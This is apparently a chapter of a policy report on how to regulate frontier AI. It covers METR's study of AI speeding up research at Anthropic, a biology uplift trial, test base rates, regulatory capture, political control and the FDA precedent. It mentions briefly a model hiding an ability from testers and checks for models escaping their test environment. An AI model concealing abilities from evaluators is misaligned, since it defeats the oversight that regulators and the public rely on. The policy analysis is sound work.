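### What only the developer knows

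Some dangers are easier to see in a company's internal records than in a model's answers. For example, if AI systems are speeding up AI research, powerful models may arrive sooner than regulators have planned for. Testers can't measure that speed-up by questioning a model already on sale.

METR spent much of 2026 trying to find out how far this was happening at Anthropic. In May it reviewed the company's February report on the subject and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how people used its models. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its sample size and framing, and because it is difficult to get accurate answers to such questions. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before it could fully automate that research. Much of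 the evidence behind the report was not public, and METR had seen some of it only through other work with the company.

Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version gave a central estimate only slightly under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

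METR published a fuller study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. METR, which took no payment, had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at the company for more than eleven weeks. Its staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

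METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate rests partly on an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but was very unsure of that figure.

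Internal data made a real difference to these conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, at Mythos, and had otherwise continued at the same rate. Including the models that Anthropic had kept for its own use made that argument much harder to defend. Mowshowitz also notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

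The public cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is legitimate, since publishing the details might speed up what METR was worried about. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the study but wanted Congress to subpoena the full version.

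The study is good evidence that outsiders with enough access can recognise something important inside a company, and it took fewer people than a typical bank supervision team. But METR said it would not be surprised if progress had actually sped up by a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it. An official with the same access might still have had to decide what to do without knowing whether progress had sped up slightly or tripled in speed.

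### A trial with real laboratory work

Biological risk is hard to judge in a different way, because the danger depends on what a person can do with a model's advice. Developers rely heavily on written tests of biological knowledge, and frontier models outperform experts on some of them. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that score well on these tests also help novices succeed at laboratory work.

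Researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and frontier AI models with the safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know which group anyone was in.

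Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further through almost all of the intermediate steps. The researchers' pooled estimate was that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

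So few people finished that the main comparison is weak. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The trial is fairly good evidence against a huge effect on beginners, but it cannot show whether AI gave them no help or a moderate amount.

Claude Opus 4 was one of the models in the trial. When Anthropic released it in May 2025, it adopted stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons. The trial suggests that the danger from beginners was lower than many people feared, but it does not show that Anthropic was wrong to be careful, because Anthropic was worried about the worst case and the trial measured the average beginner. Hong and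 colleagues warn against using their results to estimate worst-case risk. Somebody with more training might get better advice from a model, because they would know what to ask and could spot its mistakes. But the researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

The age of the models is a bigger problem for a regulator. They were the best that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered in mid-2025, and two newer ones, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available to participants before the trial ended. The researchers published their results in February 2026. By December all the models were more than a year old, so the results are a poor guide to what a beginner could do with current ones. A regulator who waited for this quality of evidence before every decision would always be judging last year's models. Regular trials would still help a regulator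 judge how far to rely on the quicker written tests.

### How good does a test need to be?

If dangerous models are rare, a fairly accurate test can still be wrong about most of the models it flags. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of new models are dangerous, and that a test flags 70% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. About seven in eight of the flagged models would then be safe.

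Out of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous and 980 are safe. The test flags 14 of the dangerous models and 98 of the safe ones. Only 14 of the 112 flagged models, or 12.5%, are therefore dangerous, though that is about six times the rate among all 1,000. Of the 888 models the test clears, six are dangerous, or about 0.7%.

Whether the regulator should then delay a model's release depends on the cost of delay. Suppose that a dangerous model would cause £10 billion of harm, and that delay would let the developer fix it and avoid all of that harm. Delay is worthwhile if it costs less than the probability of danger multiplied by £10 billion, which is £1.25 billion for a flagged model and about £68 million for a cleared one.

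| Cost of delaying a model | Flagged model | Cleared model | Does the test change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about £68 million | Delay | Delay | No |
| Between £68 million and £1.25 billion | Delay | Release | Yes |
| Above £1.25 billion | Release | Release | No |

So the test is useful only if delay costs between about 0.7% and 12.5% of the harm avoided. Without a test, the regulator would delay every model if delay cost less than £200 million, which is 2% of the harm, and release every model if it cost more. If delay costs less than £200 million, the test therefore prevents needless delays to safe models, and if it costs more, the test catches some dangerous models that the regulator would otherwise release.

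Two people can agree about a test's accuracy and still disagree about whether to require it, because they expect different amounts of harm from a bad model. Someone who thinks such a model could kill millions of people may want to delay even the models that pass, while someone who thinks the worst likely result is a week of disruption for some IT departments may want to release even the ones that fail. A more accurate test would affect the decision across a wider range of estimates of harm, but it would not settle which estimate is right.

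A second test can help a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's mistakes. If it were as accurate as the first, a model that both tests flagged would have a 50% chance of being dangerous. In practice the mistakes may be related, because a model that hides an ability from one team may hide it from another that uses similar methods. The assumption that 2% of models are dangerous is also only a guess. If 20% were dangerous, about 64% of the models flagged by a single test would be dangerous, and so would nearly 8% of the models it cleared.

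### Harm that nobody can undo

A regulator could let the developer release a flagged model, watch what happened and withdraw it at the first sign of trouble, instead of delaying it. If withdrawal would prevent 95% of the £10 billion of harm, delaying the release would avoid only the other £500 million, and delaying a flagged model would be worth at most about £63 million. For many ordinary faults, release and close monitoring is the better policy, since real users can reveal problems that testers would never find.

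That policy fails if the harm is irreversible and happens before anyone can respond. Withdrawing a model does not stop an epidemic it has already helped to start. With an open-weight model, the harm might develop slowly enough for officials to see it coming, but they couldn't recall the files. In both cases most of the £10 billion is at stake from the moment of release, so learning more afterwards doesn't help much. Delaying the release keeps both choices open, because officials can still allow it next month if the evidence is reassuring.

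Delaying a model helps only if people use the time, for example to repair a safeguard, run a better test or warn the maintainers of vulnerable software. Delay can also cause irreversible harm. If the model would have helped researchers find a treatment sooner, some patients may die waiting. The possibility of irreversible harm is therefore a much stronger reason for a short delay with specific work planned than for an indefinite one.

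### Detailed rules or broad principles

A law could specify exactly what should happen after a bad test result, or let officials decide. A detailed rule might require developers to test for particular abilities by a set method, while a broad principle might require only that their systems be safe and secure. Rules give developers more certainty and cost less to enforce, which partly offsets the drawbacks that supporters of supervision see in them. Principles adapt better to new circumstances.

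*From Principles to Rules* favours starting with principles under close oversight, and calls for governments to build up their regulators' abilities urgently. It expects the law to become more detailed over time. This advice rests on seven assumptions, including that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices but have different incentives from the public, and that regulators have limited expertise and information. The paper also assumes that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules for them. It accepts that heavier use of rules might be preferable if these assumptions are wrong.

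METR's work supports the assumption about judging practices. Its reviewers could explain why Anthropic's February argument was weak without needing a detailed rule on how to write such a report. Anthropic's August statement illustrates the trouble with a numerical limit. If a legal duty applied once AI doubled the speed of research, a company at 1.97 times would have a strong incentive to insist it was below the limit. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

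The assumption that regulators lack expertise is a bigger problem for principles, which rely on regulators' judgement. An official who knows much less than the developer will lose most arguments about whether a model is "safe and secure". A government without good testers may do better with a few crude rules, such as a ban on running hacking tests with a live internet connection unless somebody is watching in real time. That rule would also have helped AISI in July, even though AISI has good testers.

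In the worked example, a law that set the outcome by banning every flagged model would block 98 safe models to stop 14 dangerous ones. The law could instead set a procedure, requiring a second, more thorough test after every flag. That rule would be just as clear, and it would leave the final decision to people who had seen more evidence.

### One team of testers or many

Few people can do this work well, so a government has to decide whether to bring them together or spread them among regulators, whose budgets and technical staff vary greatly. Relins and Birks studied the problem in policing, and their argument applies to other public services too.

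Police forces have long used narrow AI systems for tasks such as matching faces. To build one, developers have to define the task, collect examples with known answers and measure how often the system is wrong. Much of the safety work therefore happens during development. An officer can ask a general-purpose model to summarise a witness statement without anyone having done this work for that task. The summary may mislead by leaving out an important fact even if every sentence is true, and there may be no agreed standard for measuring that. Relins and Birks argue that safety checks have become optional, and that neither expert evaluation nor a human check on each output is a reliable substitute for the testing involved in building a narrow system.

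They want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until there is adequate evidence. They also call for a coordinated national safety infrastructure that is independent enough to produce that evidence and has the authority to decide when responsible use is possible. The case for pooling this work is strong, because any tendency a model has to invent facts or absorb prejudices from its training data stays with it whichever force uses it. It would be wasteful for each of the 43 territorial police forces in England and Wales to investigate the same model separately.

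But Relins and Birks also point out that evidence from one setting often transfers poorly to another, and that behaviour which is harmless in one use may be harmful in the next. This limits what a central team can do. A central laboratory could discover that a model often omits details from long documents, but somebody who knows domestic violence cases would have to check its summaries against the original statements to find out whether it omits the details that matter in such a case. The central team needs the AI specialists, but each service still needs a few people who can recognise a bad answer and know when to call the specialists in.

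Testers can share tools as well as staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes already use Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations. They suggest AISI could also help set requirements for private testing firms, which Britain's national accreditation service would then certify. They warn against stretching AISI's staff too thinly, and certified firms would share the routine work, leaving those staff for the hardest cases.

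Pooling oversight in one team is most valuable for work inside AI developers. Anthropic gave METR's small team access to sensitive records and about 15 interviews, and would be much less likely to give 19 separate regulators the same access. A single team could also compare several developers, which a bank or medicines regulator would rarely have a reason to do.

Relying on one team is dangerous because everyone then shares its mistakes. METR and AISI learned different things about Mythos 5 partly because they tested it for different purposes. A government could therefore pool most of its testers and still pay a separate group to try other methods on the most capable models. An outside group might also keep its access when the main team loses it, as AISI did for 17 days in the autumn.

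## Capture, political control and the cost of concentrating authority

A single regulator for all frontier developers could also fail even if its testers made no mistakes. It might gradually adopt the companies' point of view. A president or minister might use it to punish one company or protect another. Even an honest and independent regulator might hold back useful products for too little gain in safety.

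Guha, Lawrence and colleagues described many of these trade-offs in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), before most of the current bills in Congress existed. They studied four kinds of proposal for the United States (disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing) and found that each could do little about the harm it targets, or could serve one aim, such as control over dangerous models, at the expense of another, such as competition. They thought licensing was especially prone to capture, and cited research linking lobbying by doctors' groups to a higher chance that a state would license health care occupations.

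### How companies gain influence over a regulator

*Regulatory capture* happens when a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. This can happen without bribery, because a body that oversees five or six companies gets most of its information from them, hires some of its best staff from them and loses others to them. Its officials talk to developers every week and may never meet anyone from a water company. Anderljung and colleagues listed capture among the possible side effects of their proposals, and warned that a regulator with too little expertise is more vulnerable because it knows so much less than the companies.

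OpenAI's proposal for an American framework would build in this dependence. CAISI would develop the missing tests for severe risks "in conjunction with the firms being measured", as the Institute for Security and Technology put it. The firms know their models better than anyone, so excluding them would probably make the tests worse. But a company that helps design a test can steer it away from its own models' weaknesses.

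Companies can also shape the rules before a regulator exists. Guha and colleagues describe how Pymetrics, which sold AI hiring software, built a tool for auditing such software. The company then worked with a political strategy firm to lobby for a New York City law requiring bias audits, and secured seven co-sponsors for the bill. The law may still be good, but Pymetrics had an obvious interest in it.

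David Sacks, the investor who was President Trump's AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of something similar on a larger scale. He says the company uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it could easily follow (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*). Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors. The company's June 2026 proposal fits Amodei's description. According to Quartz (2026), it would have covered only models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending.

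The bill that Anthropic circulated in October fits Sacks's theory less well, because critics thought it was too lenient on the leading developers, including Anthropic. A company's influence can make rules too weak as well as too burdensome for its rivals, and rules that are too weak are worse for public safety.

People also move between the government and the industry. In 2025 Ben Buchanan, who had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, was reportedly advising Anthropic, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. The article also noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had scaled up their lobbying in Washington. Sacks came to the White House from Craft Ventures, an investment firm he co-founded. Its investments include the AI coding company Replit and the defence contractor Anduril, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile of him by the campaign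 group Revolving Door Project. The Commerce Department also chose a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher to run CAISI, but later abandoned that choice.

This shows how few people move among the important jobs, and why strict rules against such moves would make recruitment harder. It doesn't show that anybody favoured a past employer, a future one or an investment. Anderljung and colleagues suggest making officials wait before they join a company they have regulated, rotating them between roles, and consulting a wide range of interest groups and independent experts. A waiting period would be the hardest to impose. AISI already pays less than private companies, and a researcher who would later have to spend a year outside such a fast-moving field might never apply.

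### Whether many regulators are harder to capture

A company seeking lenient treatment from a dozen regulators would have to win over each of them. Banks and hospitals that buy AI also lobby their sector regulators, and they want it to be reliable. If the financial regulator became too trusting of a developer, the medicines regulator might still notice a problem and speak up.

But a regulator with two AI specialists has to believe more of what a developer tells it than one with a hundred. Elizabeth Denham warned that technology companies could play regulators off against each other. An AI developer could do this by giving each regulator a slightly different account of the same model, so that none of them had the whole picture.

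Deployers usually can't choose the weakest regulator. A bank's loan software, for example, falls under the financial regulator whatever the bank prefers. Developers have more choice, since they can train models in another country or lobby another legislature. Anderljung and colleagues suggest applying a country's rules to any model that people there can use, wherever it was trained. That would remove most of the reason to move, as long as the developer wants to keep that country as a market.

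The American states are a useful test of whether spreading authority helps. In 2025 a software trade association urged New York's lawmakers to withdraw the RAISE Act, Transformer reported, but the state passed it anyway. A company that fails to stop a state law can still ask Congress to override it. If Congress then gave all authority over frontier risks to one federal office, no state could compensate if that office were lenient.

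### A power that politicians could misuse

An official who can block a model may be able to influence a company without blocking one. Suppose two rival developers submit models in the same week, and the regulator clears one in ten days and the other in sixty, saying the second needed more tests. If the second company's chief executive had recently criticised the president, outsiders could not easily tell whether the delay was a precaution or retaliation, and the company might avoid such criticism in future.

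Anderljung and colleagues concede that the power they propose has "real potential for abuse" by narrow political interests or by corrupt or authoritarian governments. They do not settle what checks this power needs or how little of it would be enough.

The American action against Anthropic in June raised the same suspicion, even though no central regulator was involved. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, a commentary on the episode, reports that some critics saw the export controls as a threat to free speech. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, calls the government's current methods "vulnerable to politics and personality" and recommends a statutory agency to review the security of AI models.

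Doing without a central regulator does not keep politicians from intervening in frontier AI. A statute creating one could at least require officials to give reasons, set time limits and let companies appeal. But it would give every later president a power designed for intervening, and routine delays attract less attention than an emergency order. The statute would also have to stop officials from using improvised powers instead.

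### The exchange over an American agency

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, put the idea of an independent agency to Sacks in June 2026. On 10 September Khanna (2026) called for "a federal agency like we have for nuclear power and airplanes". Developers would need certification that they could contain their models, including by having kill switches and requiring human permission before a model rewrote itself. Releasing a model without certification would be a crime. He also wanted compulsory insurance, liability for AI agents on the open internet, and protection for whistleblowers.

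Later that month Khanna planned a bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026).

Sacks objected to such an agency in August, in his argument with Amodei. Kahn reports that Sacks called it "a DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle offices that Americans associate with long waits. Sacks predicted that models would queue for approval and that the US would be at a disadvantage against China, which would not adopt the same constraints. He also thinks AI is too powerful to centralise.

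The length of the queue depends on which models need approval. A handful of developers with a few major releases each would create little backlog if the agency had enough testers. But Guha and colleagues warned that more models could need a licence as smaller ones caught up with the leaders, and that updates and renewals would add to the work. Requiring approval for every update could delay security fixes.

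Kahn's main reply to Sacks is that regulated industries can still be competitive. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. That is true, but restaurants are cheap to open compared with frontier AI companies, and no inspector can close all of them at once. Kahn makes a better point about China, which already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content, but this does not show that China would accept tests for weapons risks.

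Of Sacks's objections, only his complaint about centralisation is specific to a single agency. His worries about queues and China would apply to any compulsory approval before release, and if three regulators each had to approve a model, there would be three queues.

### Independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Khanna's two examples differ in independence. Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as an independent agency, while the Federal Aviation Administration is part of the Transportation Department. Independence traditionally meant that a president could dismiss an agency's leaders only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty.

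The Supreme Court largely ended that protection on 29 June 2026, when it held by six votes to three that Congress could not restrict the president's power to dismiss members of the FTC. The judgment directly concerns only the FTC, but similar protections at dozens of other bodies are now legally weak, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Court's reasoning covers agencies that issue binding rules, decide cases or sue on the government's behalf, and an AI regulator would probably do all three. On the same day, the Court kept the protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI commission would lack.

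In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) proposes a commission of five members, arguing that a group deliberates more and brings in more perspectives than a single head. He thinks Congress probably lacks the power to make the commission independent. A president could instead publicly promise not to dismiss members without good cause, but no court would enforce that promise, so it would be weakest under a president who wanted to control the commission.

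Congress can still require Senate approval of appointments, a quorum for a commission to act, or more than a bare majority for certain decisions. If the president's party held three of Sunstein's five seats and restricting a model took four votes, at least one member from outside the party would have to agree that the danger was real.

The Congressional Research Service notes that such rules could slow an agency down or stop it acting. In an emergency, a few vacancies could leave the commission unable to stop a dangerous model. Congress could reduce that risk by letting the chair alone issue a temporary order and requiring four votes to extend it. Voting rules also do little to prevent favouritism, since a president who wanted the commission to leave a company alone could dismiss the members who disagreed.

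The main alternatives to a commission are an office under a minister, like the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary, and a licensed private checker, like that bill's IVOs:

| | Who chooses it | Who can remove it | Who pays for it | What courts can review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Commission (Sunstein's outline)** | The president, with the Senate's consent | Probably the president, at will | Congress, or perhaps a compulsory charge on AI companies | Rules and penalties, and probably emergency orders |
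| **Office under a minister (FRONTIER Act)** | The Secretary of Commerce | The Secretary, and possibly the president directly | Mostly the department, since the bill provides no budget | Final orders to suspend a model |
| **Licensed private checker (FRONTIER Act)** | The developer, from among licensed bodies | The Under Secretary can revoke its licence | The developer | Little, since it gives advice and is immune from most lawsuits |

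An office under a minister is the most exposed to political control, because the minister alone can change its priorities. In August Khanna wrote to the commerce secretary about the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had no permanent head. He cited reports that it had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026). The vacancy, rather than political pressure, may explain the change, but an office legally required to publish would at least have had to give a reason for stopping.

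Political control also has an advantage, because voters can remove a government that takes foolish risks but cannot remove a commissioner. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the Department of AI Senator Sanders wants would have a place in the Cabinet. Responsibility for its failures would therefore be clear. But the politicians who decide how much risk the public should accept should not also decide whether a particular company's model passed a test.

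Britain has more freedom here because Parliament can protect a regulator's head from dismissal. AISI currently has no such protection.

### Private checkers and their clients

A private auditor is less exposed to political pressure than a government regulator, but more exposed to pressure from the company it audits, which chooses and pays it. Guha and colleagues give two examples of company influence from AI hiring software. HireVue advertised that its product had passed a civil rights audit, but appears to have severely limited the audit's scope, and let people read the audit only if they signed a confidentiality agreement. Pymetrics framed the questions its auditor asked.

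The FRONTIER Act's rules on access and reporting guard against some of this but do not remove the commercial pressure. An IVO that delivers a harsh report may lose its largest client, and it may not find another because there are so few very large developers.

An industry-funded body can avoid that pressure if companies cannot choose a different one. In July the Trump administration was considering an AI regulator modelled on Finra, the private body that oversees American brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal (2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had published a similar plan, in which AI companies would pay for a standards body with a board of independent technical experts. Every company would have to contribute, so none could punish the body for an unfavourable result by switching to another.

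The companies could still influence the proposed body together. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX all praised Hassabis's plan, and the administration's version would let the AI industry and Wall Street help set the safety standards. The companies may just have wanted something more predictable than the improvised actions of June. Before copying the plan, Congress should ask who could dismiss the board and whether the companies could cut its budget.

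Another safeguard is public oversight of the IVOs themselves. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, Congress created a public board to set standards for company auditors and inspect their work. Guha and colleagues cite research showing that the board's inspections improved audits, yet it expected to find deficiencies in 40% of the audits it inspected in 2022. Similar oversight of IVOs would probably help, but it would need its own staff with an understanding of AI.

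### What the regulation would cost

The burdens of a regulator include its own budget, the work companies do to comply, delayed products, and companies that never start. Its budget is easy to measure, but it is almost impossible to measure the effect of companies never starting.

Most of the measured costs that Guha and colleagues cite come from other fields, so they don't measure what testing a frontier model would cost. One study of 63 new drugs and biological products put the median cost of bringing one to market at $1.141 billion. That figure covers research and development, much of which companies would do without a regulator, so it greatly overstates the cost of regulation. The results on occupational licensing are mixed. A 2015 White House report found that licensing reduces employment in licensed occupations, while some health care studies found that quality improved after licensing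 began.

A few people can review a developer. METR's autumn study of Anthropic took a little more than half a person-year of work, excluding the time of Anthropic's own staff. A regulator would have to do much more, but AISI's annual budget of £80 million is less than a quarter of 1% of the $65 billion a year that Anthropic was on course to earn in August, according to Kahn.

Smaller companies are more vulnerable because much of the compliance work costs the same whatever a company's size. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. That is about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue, 4% of revenue for a company at Anthropic's proposed $500 million threshold, and 40% for a company at the FRONTIER Act's $50 million threshold for large developers. But the Act covers a company as a large developer only if it also spends at least $1 billion on AI over three years. The compliance cost is about 6% of that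 spending, which is a burden but probably not enough to close the company.

Exempting smaller companies could also leave dangerous models outside the rules. Guha and colleagues point out that OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT, so a company does not need a large market share to build an important model. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that governments could instead subsidise smaller companies' compliance, which would keep the safety rules in place at some cost to taxpayers. Overly strict rules could also obstruct outside researchers who look for flaws. Stanford HAI's *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), a policy brief based on Guha and colleagues' work, includes this danger in its case against licensing.

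Delay may be the most serious drawback, though estimates of it for AI are mostly guesses. Guha and colleagues cite figures showing that American drug regulators took a median of 2.8 years to review a new drug between 1986 and 1992, and 10.1 months to review a standard application in 2018. Reviews may have become faster partly because regulators accepted weaker evidence. A ten-month wait would be far too long for frontier models, since Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 in about three months. The American voluntary framework allows up to 30 days.

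The harm from a 30-day delay would depend on the model and on whether some customers could use it during the wait. During the limited launch of GPT-5.6, most of OpenAI's customers went without its improvements for 12 days but could still use the previous model. In the summer the British government was studying the economic and security risks of losing access to frontier models, according to a *Financial Times* report that Kahn describes. The results could help to estimate the harm from delay, although losing access altogether would be much worse than waiting a month.

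### If several regulators had the same powers

A fair comparison gives central and sector regulators the same powers, because a strong central regulator will always look more dangerous than weak sector regulators. For example, Parliament could let the medicines, financial and communications regulators each demand tests from the Californian developer and block its model in their own fields.

The developer's costs would rise because it would have to satisfy three regulators instead of one. Fixed costs are a drawback of any demanding regulation, and a bigger one with several regulators unless they accept each other's tests. Capture would also remain a danger, since all three would still need the developer's information and would compete for the same few specialists. However, one regulator's leniency would affect only its own field, and the other two might expose it.

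Political control is a stronger objection to a central regulator, because a single order could cut off every customer's access to a model. Dividing authority among agencies protects companies less in the United States since *Slaughter*, because a president can now probably dismiss the leaders of most of the agencies involved. But the president would still need several agencies to act, each with its own staff and legal limits, and a refusal by one would be hard to hide.

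If a central regulator held the model back because of its hacking ability, a hospital waiting for better diagnostic software would have to wait too, whereas the medicines regulator could have let the hospital go ahead. However, none of the three regulators could stop the customer with the stolen credit card, because he belongs to no regulated field. Only an order that covers everyone would reach him, so it makes sense to reserve such orders for severe public-safety risks, with a short time limit, published reasons where secrecy allows, and a quick appeal to a court.

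## What medicines, nuclear power, finance and biotechnology show

Governments already keep dangerous products off the market in some industries, and both sides of the AI debate cite the results. In 2023 Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license the most capable AI and could revoke those licences. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, two critics of such plans, warned that an "FDA for algorithms", a reference to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves American medicines, would contribute to technological stagnation. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a study by the AI Now Institute, an American research group, quotes both views.

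Supporters of a central regulator tend to cite medicines and nuclear power, while supporters of sector oversight can point to biotechnology. Finance is the most useful comparison, because the United States and Britain had organised their regulators very differently before the same crisis.

### Medicines

The FDA gained its powers slowly, mostly after people had been hurt. A 1906 law let the government act against impure or mislabelled medicines only after they went on sale, and officials had to prove their case in court. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006), a history from the FDA's magazine, describes a former shirt salesman who sold an extract of horsetail weed as a treatment for diabetes. A jury found in his favour even though the government produced the death certificates of diabetics who had taken it.

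In 1937 a Tennessee company began selling a liquid form of a popular drug for throat infections. Its laboratory had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and smell but not whether it was poisonous, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models. The liquid contained a chemical related to antifreeze, and 107 people died. Congress then required companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it, although an application still succeeded automatically if the FDA didn't act in time. In 1962, after doctors in Western Europe had linked the sleeping pill thalidomide to thousands of birth defects, Congress required companies to wait for the FDA's approval and to show in well-controlled studies that a drug worked.

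Approval also changed what companies knew about their own products. Before 1962, many drugs did not work for the conditions on their labels. Once companies needed good studies to sell a drug, they paid for them. The AI Now Institute considers this one of the main lessons for AI, since developers have little reason to publish what they know about their models. In Tech Policy Press' *An FDA for AI?*, Connor Dunlop argues that approval before sale helps narrow the gap between what developers know and what regulators know.

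This kind of oversight takes money. The FDA had a budget of $7.2 billion in 2024, while the FTC, which did much of the American enforcement on AI, had $430 million in 2023, according to the AI Now Institute's *The Food and Drug Administration*. Companies have paid fees towards drug reviews since 1992, and the money allowed the FDA to increase its reviewing staff by 60%. The fees also give companies some influence. By one estimate in the AI Now Institute's *Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter*, the fees pay for 65% of the FDA's work, and companies negotiate every five years over how the agency will use them.

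Even a well-funded agency with good trials misses some risks. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The AI Now Institute finds that the FDA's power drops sharply once a product is on the market, so the decision before sale matters even more.

### Copying the FDA for AI

Drug approval relies on a defined product, on trials that compare patients who take it with similar patients who don't, and on broad agreement among doctors about what counts as a benefit, such as longer survival. A frontier model has no fixed list of uses, its developer may update it every few weeks, and customers connect it to other software, so a reviewer has much less evidence on which to base a decision.

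Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a leading history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell argued in *An FDA for AI? Pitfalls and Plausibility of Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that a simple copy of drug approval would fit frontier AI badly. The product is hard to define, and officials can't list the possible harms, let alone say how likely each one is. Harm can also spread to people who never used the model, whereas a pill's side effects mostly fall on the patient. Several companies may also share responsibility for a finished system. But Carpenter and Ezell thought that better tests, and experience with other kinds of AI regulation, could later make approval more workable.

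The AI Now Institute takes no position on whether to create a new agency. It argues that the FDA's methods suit AI applications best, because officials can test a product such as diagnostic software for the purpose its maker has declared. Finding every harm from the underlying model in advance may be impossible, so the institute suggests that regulators look instead to finance, where officials try to stop one firm's failure from spreading. It would still require developers to document their models, because nobody can properly evaluate the diagnostic software without that information. This is a fairly good argument for dividing oversight between sector regulators and a central one.

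It would also require developers to show that their products are useful, which most AI safety proposals leave out. The FRONTIER Act's private checkers would need evidence of benefits to apply the bill's safety standard. A hospital could measure whether software improves diagnoses, but it is much less clear what a developer would measure for a model with millions of uses.

*Certified Safe* tries to avoid these problems by borrowing from aviation. A developer would need permission before a large training run. During training, the regulator and the developer would agree on a list of requirements for that model and an experiment to test each one. The paper acknowledges that a complete list would be difficult to write. It also cites a 2024 forecast that the cost of training a model would fall from more than $150 million at the time to $1 million by 2028. The regulator would soon have far too many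 models to approve unless it raised the threshold, which would cause it to miss dangerous ones.

Carpenter and Ezell's doubts apply most strongly to a regulator that would declare a model safe in general. They apply less to one that checks only whether a model can help make a weapon or escape its test environment, because officials can define those dangers in advance. But passing such a check would mean much less than FDA approval does, and the public might not understand the difference.

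### Nuclear power

Until 1975, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress separated the two jobs and gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). CAISI has a similar double role today.

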